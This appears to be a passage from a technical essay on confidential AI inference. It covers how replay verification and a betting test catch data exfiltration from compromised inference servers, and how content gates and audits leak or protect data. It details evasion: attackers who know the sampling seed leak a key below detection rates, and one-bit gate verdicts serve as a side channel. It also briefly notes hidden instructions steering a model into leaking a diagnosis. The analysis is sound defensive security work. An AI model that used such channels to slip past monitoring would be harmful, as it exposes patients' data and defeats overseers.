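1. The company collects answers while it knows that the server is honest. It uses 125 of them to set seven thresholds for the margin.
2. It uses another 125 to estimate how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at or above each threshold. It takes a cautiously high estimate, in case the sample was lucky.
3. For each threshold, the gambler starts with a stake of 1. After every new answer, the stake grows if the answer contains such a mismatch and shrinks a little if it doesn't. The gambler can use only earlier answers to decide how much to bet.
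4. The test averages the seven stakes and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200.

Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch above some threshold. The gambler might place bets that multiply the stake by 3.7 after such an answer and by 0.7 after any other. With an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If an attack raises the share of answers with such a mismatch to 50%, the stake typically grows by about 60% per answer and passes 200 times its starting value after about 11 answers.

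Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a game with no expected gain has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 200. The false-alarm risk from the betting is therefore at most 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that the honest rates in step 2 were too low. The total risk of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is therefore at most 1%, whereas the hard alarm will eventually go off on any service.

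That guarantee holds only while the honest traffic resembles the calibration data. If the hospital started using the model for a new kind of question, or the company updated its software, the company might have to calibrate again. It would also have to be sure nobody had compromised the server before the first calibration.

### Attackers with and without the seed

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker needs it to tell which token the verification server expects and how close other tokens came to being chosen. An attacker who knows the seed can make stolen data resemble the noise in honest outputs, but only by sending less data.

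Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested one attack without the seed, which sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, depending on the model. They also tested three rates with the seed: 0.007 to 0.010, 0.017 to 0.026, and 0.030 to 0.047 bits per token. None of the 1,000 honest streams for each model set off the new alarm.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: median responses before the alarm | With the seed: streams caught at the lowest, middle and highest rates |
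|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test caught every stream from the attacker without the seed. Against the attacker with the seed, it nearly always failed on the two models with the most noise in honest runs. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A small rounding difference might change which parts a token goes through and so have larger effects, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to establish this.

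For the hospital, an attacker who has the seed is more realistic than one who doesn't. An inference server normally samples the tokens itself and needs the seed to do it, so an intruder who controls the server also has the seed. To keep the seed secret, the company would have to move sampling into a separate, isolated component.

In other respects, the tests helped the attacker. Besides the text, the accomplice received detailed token probabilities, which some commercial services, including Anthropic's, don't provide. Withholding them would defeat the accomplice in these tests, though an attacker could probably still leak data without them at a lower rate.

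The test conditions also favored the defender, because each server handled one request at a time. A busy server would probably produce more mismatches even without an attack, which would make a real attack harder to detect. Each set of 1,000 streams also reuses the same 250 answers, so a result of 100% doesn't mean the test would catch every attack on a new system.

### A key compared with the weights

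At the lowest rate on Llama-3.2-3B, the attacker sent 0.0069 bits per token, and the test caught none of the 1,000 streams. Stealing a secret at that rate takes about 145 tokens per bit.

| Secret | Size | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the weights | 256 bits | About 37,000 | 5 minutes, at one hospital's 10,000 answers a day |
| A name and diagnosis | 400 bits | About 58,000 | 8 minutes, at the same rate |
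| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | About 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | Nearly 13 years, on a service that sends a terabyte of text a day |

The times assume 1,000 tokens per answer. Like a volume cap, verification can make stealing the weights impractically slow, but a key or a patient's diagnosis can still leak within minutes. A single stream in the experiment was long enough to leak the key, since its 250 responses contained about 52,000 tokens and leaking it takes 37,000.

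The company therefore has to keep the key away from the inference server where possible, for example by having a separate component decrypt the weights.

### The cost of checking

The company can catch a large theft by replaying a random sample of answers. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers carried stolen data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. The required sample size doesn't depend on how busy the service is. But if an attacker needed only 37 answers to send out a key, a company that checked 1% of its traffic would have a 69% chance of checking none of them.

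Replaying everything would take a lot of computing for the hospital's kind of work, because the verification server has to process the prompt as well as the answer, and a 20-kilobyte prompt is about 5,000 tokens. If writing a token takes three to five times as much computing as reading one, replaying a 1,000-token answer would take 60 to 75% of the computing that the original took. That share would be smaller for short questions with long answers.

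Random checks also can't stop an answer from leaving, because they happen after it is sent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a gate could hold each answer until the verification server approves it, and have the model rewrite any answer that fails. The doctor would then have to wait for the whole answer to be written and checked. For most services, it would be more practical to check a sample of answers and, if there is an alarm, rate-limit or isolate the affected machines.

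The same checks can find ordinary faults, which gives providers another reason to run them. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model running at 4-bit precision within 300 tokens. They mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified it.

Some services would need a different version of the check. Providers often speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. None of the three groups of experiments covers this method. Some forms of it accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more freedom to choose tokens that pass the check.

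### What a matching replay leaves open

A perfect match shows that the model would have written this answer to this prompt, but the answer may still be one that should never leave. For example, the replay will match every token when hidden instructions make the model put a diagnosis into a search query, or when a user gets it to explain how to make a weapon. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method does not protect against a model revealing its own weights as intended behaviour. Pattern filters and limits on destinations are still useful here because they check what a message contains and where it is going.

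The replay also covers only text that the model generates. It can check the wording of a tool call if the log records everything the model had read up to that point, including the results of earlier calls. It can't check a spreadsheet that the workload produced by running a program. To check the spreadsheet, the company would have to run the program again on a trusted machine or restrict the file to a format simple enough to inspect. Logs, telemetry and crash dumps come from other software and need their own rules.

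The hospital can do the replay itself only if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, it has to rely on a verification server that the company runs, which holds another copy of the weights and is therefore another target for thieves. That server needs very little outgoing bandwidth because it only reports verdicts. But it needs the full prompt for every answer it checks, so each check puts a copy of a patient's record on a second machine.

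## Who may read the outputs in order to check them

Like the verification server, any gate that checks content has to read patients' records, although the hospital chose confidential computing to keep outsiders from reading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares what the data owner needs to an encrypted channel that only the data owner and the model can read or alter. A content filter at the exit would also have to read the data the model sends through that channel.

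The people who want this filter also want different things from it.

| Party | What it wants kept in | What it wants to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| User (the doctor) | Her questions, sometimes from her employer too | The whole answer, unaltered |
| Data owner (the hospital) | Patients' records | Every output that could carry a record, including tool calls and logs |
| Model owner (the company) | The weights, the model's architecture, and perhaps its filter rules | Prompts and answers, for misuse and attempts to copy the model |
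| Host (the cloud provider) | Little of its own, but it wants to show that it cannot read the others' data | Outgoing traffic, in case a tenant attacks someone |
| Auditor | Its test questions | The model's responses, and the gate's code and rules |

Most of what one party wants to inspect is information that another party wants to keep secret. The company cannot search prompts for misuse, for example, without some person or program reading patients' records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user and the data owner as one party, but a doctor who asks about her own illness may not want the hospital to read the answer.

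### Output handling in the confidential inference paper

A June 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, distinguishes the confidentiality of data (prompts and answers) from that of the model (weights and architecture). A system can provide either or both. If it protects only the model, the cloud provider can read and filter every answer as usual.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the model owner be able to audit where its weights go inside the system, but they make the equivalent right for the data owner optional. They acknowledge that without this right, the hospital would have to trust the company as well as the cloud provider.

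Their design has three components:

- The inference service consists of an enclave that runs the model and programs on the host that carry its traffic.
- The provisioning procedure encrypts the weights and controls who can decrypt them.
- The build environment produces the enclave's software.

None of these is a safety check, and where one could run depends on how the system encrypts answers. If encryption ends at the cloud provider, the provider can run a misuse filter but also sees the patients' records. If the enclave encrypts each answer for the doctor, the filter has to run inside the enclave or on the hospital's side. The paper also says the enclave program must do nothing with the data that inference doesn't strictly require, which, read literally, would rule out a misuse filter.

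The accompanying post, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), describes a design in which a server reads each prompt in plain text and re-encrypts it. A small trusted program, the loader, then decrypts the prompt for the chip that runs the model, and encrypts the answer before it leaves. Anthropic says it may eventually have the loader limit outgoing bandwidth and require a safety classifier's signature before the model runs. Only the bandwidth limit would apply to outputs, because the signature would cover the request, before any answer exists.

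Anthropic calls this a sketch of early research. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a competing system, describes the joint paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also divide the risks into two kinds. Systemic risks, such as a stolen attestation key, come with the hardware and vendor software. Introduced risks, such as an overly broad list of addresses the enclave may contact, come from how somebody builds the service. A content gate adds introduced risks because it has to parse hostile text in a place where all the data is readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party builds the enclave's software alone, the others cannot be sure what it contains, even if they have read the source code. The hospital would face the same problem with a filter that the company compiled.

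### Four ways to limit who reads

| Arrangement | Who reads the text | What the verdict can leak | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only destination and volume | Nobody new | That a message was too large or had a forbidden destination | Whoever runs the gate |
| Attested gate that releases a verdict and no text | The gate's software | Up to one bit per answer | Whoever can approve new software or load new rules |
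| Gate run by the hospital | The hospital | Little, unless the company learns what the hospital blocked | The hospital |
| Check split between the hospital and the company | Each party's checking program | Whether the other party's check failed | Each party, for its own check |

**A gate that checks only the destination and volume of outputs** keeps the promise that nobody else reads the text. Its decision to allow or block an output reveals little to the host, which already sees packet sizes and addresses. But the gate cannot catch sensitive information sent to a permitted destination, such as a diagnosis in a search query.

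**An attested gate** can read that query and report only "pass" or "block". *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes running safety classifiers inside the enclave and sending anything they flag to a second private system. That system would decide what to do, so no employee would have to read the conversation.

Even a one-bit verdict, pass or block, can leak secrets. Suppose a compromised inference server produces 10,000 answers a day and has an accomplice who sees which ones the gate blocks. By getting half of them blocked, the server could send one bit per answer and leak a 256-bit key in 37 minutes, but somebody would notice that many blocks. If it triggered only ten blocks a day, the choice of which ten would still carry about 110 bits, enough to leak the key in a little over two days. Reporting only a daily total would reduce the leak to at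 most about 13 bits a day.

The person who writes the rules can also use them to learn about the text being checked. If a rule blocks any answer about an HIV-positive patient, a blocked answer reveals the patient's diagnosis. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no rules could single out one patient among a million. The hospital should care as much about who can change the rules as about who can read the text. As with the logging settings, attestation reveals a change only if the rules are part of the measured image.

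Aggregate statistics are easier to protect than individual answers. *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, by Lagzdin and Ramage, describes a Google system in which a language model inside a TEE analyses users' data and only aggregate results come out. The system adds noise to give differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a result. For one published chart about the Recorder app, the limit was a factor of about 2.7. The guarantee holds whatever question the developer asks, even one aimed at a single user. This method would suit a monthly report on misuse, but a gate has to allow or block individual answers, and noise would make it block the wrong ones.

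Classifiers make many mistakes even without added noise. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on chatbot conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If ten of the hospital's 10,000 daily answers were unsafe, a filter with those error rates would catch about five of them and flag about 1,100 harmless answers. A filter designed for clinical text might do much better, but there would still need to be some way to appeal wrong flags.

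**If the hospital runs the gate**, no one new reads its records. This works particularly well for tool calls, because the hospital can itself check each search query and send it to the search company. The hospital can also change the rules without asking anyone, and the gate's verdicts stay with the hospital.

A gate run by the data owner protects the other parties poorly. If an answer contains another hospital's record or a piece of the weights, the data owner has already received it by the time they check it. The model company also can't rely on a customer to block that customer's own attempts to copy the model. When a member of the public uses a chatbot, the user is also the data owner, so the gate would not prevent misuse.

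**Splitting the check** between the hospital and the company gives each a veto. The hospital's program checks for patient data, the company's program checks for misuse and stolen weights, and a message leaves only if both approve. Each program runs in a sandbox inside the boundary, so neither party's staff see the text. Either party can tighten its own rules but not loosen the other's, though either can also halt the service.

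The combined verdict still leaks information. If the company knows that its own check passed and the message didn't leave, it knows that the hospital's check failed, so the message probably contained a patient's data. The sandboxes should therefore not report individual results to their owners.

Cryptography could in principle let the parties check a message that neither program could read alone. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes enclaves and cryptographic protocols as two ways to protect each device's data until a system combines it into a sum. But adding numbers is much simpler than judging text, and homomorphic encryption is still too slow for a content classifier.

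### An auditor's test and a developer's model

In August 2026 an auditor and a developer showed how two parties can use each other's secrets without seeing them. Developers want to hide their weights from auditors, and auditors want to hide their test questions from developers, because a model trained on the questions will get a misleading score. Normally the auditor sends its questions through the developer's public interface, where the developer can read them.

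Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a protocol built on PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them launches a GPU enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
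3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together, each party can supply a mock version of its model or test for the other to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A tool called syft-restrict attests that the redacted parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network.
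7. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to whoever they chose when they submitted it.

Step 6 applies confinement to individual functions, so the auditor can accept code it cannot read. A model's code is mostly standard operations from public software libraries, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. The sequence of operations may be a trade secret, but no sequence of them can open a network connection.

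The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one H100. The auditor was AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems. It used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial that used a public model as a stand-in for Anthropic's.

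A diagram by Trask and colleagues shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave for the auditor, but in the pilot AVERI received and decrypted the model's responses, and its own staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers, and nobody published a score. The enclave controlled who received the responses, while AVERI decided how much its report revealed about its questions.

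Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the hardware maker would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees, and they don't claim that the system removes trust. In the hospital case, both would be outsiders. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the party AVERI was hiding its questions from. Given the TEE.fail attack, Google might have been able to break the guarantees without Intel's help.

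Trask and colleagues report three other weaknesses:

- Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict all of it to approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of Google's guest operating system, because the process uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

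So AVERI relied on Google for part of the code, the machine, and the evidence about both. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that Google cannot see the auditor's questions, and OpenMined says the same of the responses in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Both statements hold if Google followed the agreed procedure. The pilot gives strong protection against questions accidentally entering training data, which was one of its main purposes, but weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat.

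Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the computing overhead below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

### Agreeing on the rules

In a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z gives her own view that the choice between privacy and verification may be a "false dichotomy", because attested software can enforce safety rules without anyone collecting users' conversations. She is right that routine checks don't require human readers, and an attested gate lets the hospital replace broad trust in the company's staff with trust in specific code, rules and hardware. But the hospital and the company still have to agree on those rules, because attestation would work equally well for a gate that searched for patients' political opinions and one that searched for weapon instructions.

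Publishing the rules lets the hospital check them, but it also lets an attacker practise against them. Jin and colleagues faced this problem with a system that proves a named safety filter was running. A public program containing the filter starts in an enclave, then loads the developer's private AI agent. With each response, the enclave signs a hash of the public program together with a hash of the request and response. The user's check detected every alteration the researchers tried making to the filter, the signed document and the response. Responses took 25 to 38% longer than without the enclave.

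A dishonest developer can still experiment with the public filter until harmful text gets through, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as a proof of safety. Their system doesn't try to hide conversations from the developer. In their tests, the safety classifier ran on an outside service, which received the text it checked.

The company could instead keep its detailed rules secret and let an auditor whom both sides trust read them and sign their hash. The public part of the gate would limit what the verdicts could reveal. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the hospital, having never seen the rules, would have to trust the auditor's judgement about them.

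The rules would also have to change as attackers adapted, and each change to a measured gate needs a new approval. Code review and legal work were already the bottleneck for a single evaluation, so a service that revised its filter every week would need a much faster process. The company would have to withdraw approval from old versions of the gate. Otherwise an attacker could run an old version with a known flaw and still pass attestation, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

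Gloria Z points out another gap: an operator can run a second, unfiltered CVM beside the first, and the first one's attestation doesn't cover it. This matters more to a regulator than to the hospital, which can protect itself by sending records only to the machine with the approved gate. A regulator who wants a filter on every use of a model has to account for all the operator's chips. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware itself the biggest problem.

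The hospital and the company may find it hardest to agree on who reads the text when someone disputes a verdict. A doctor can consent to a reviewer reading her question, but the patient whose record it contains may not have agreed. Wrong verdicts are hard to correct if nobody is allowed to read the text, but if the company's staff can read whatever the filter flags, at an 11% error rate they could read more than a thousand harmless conversations a day.
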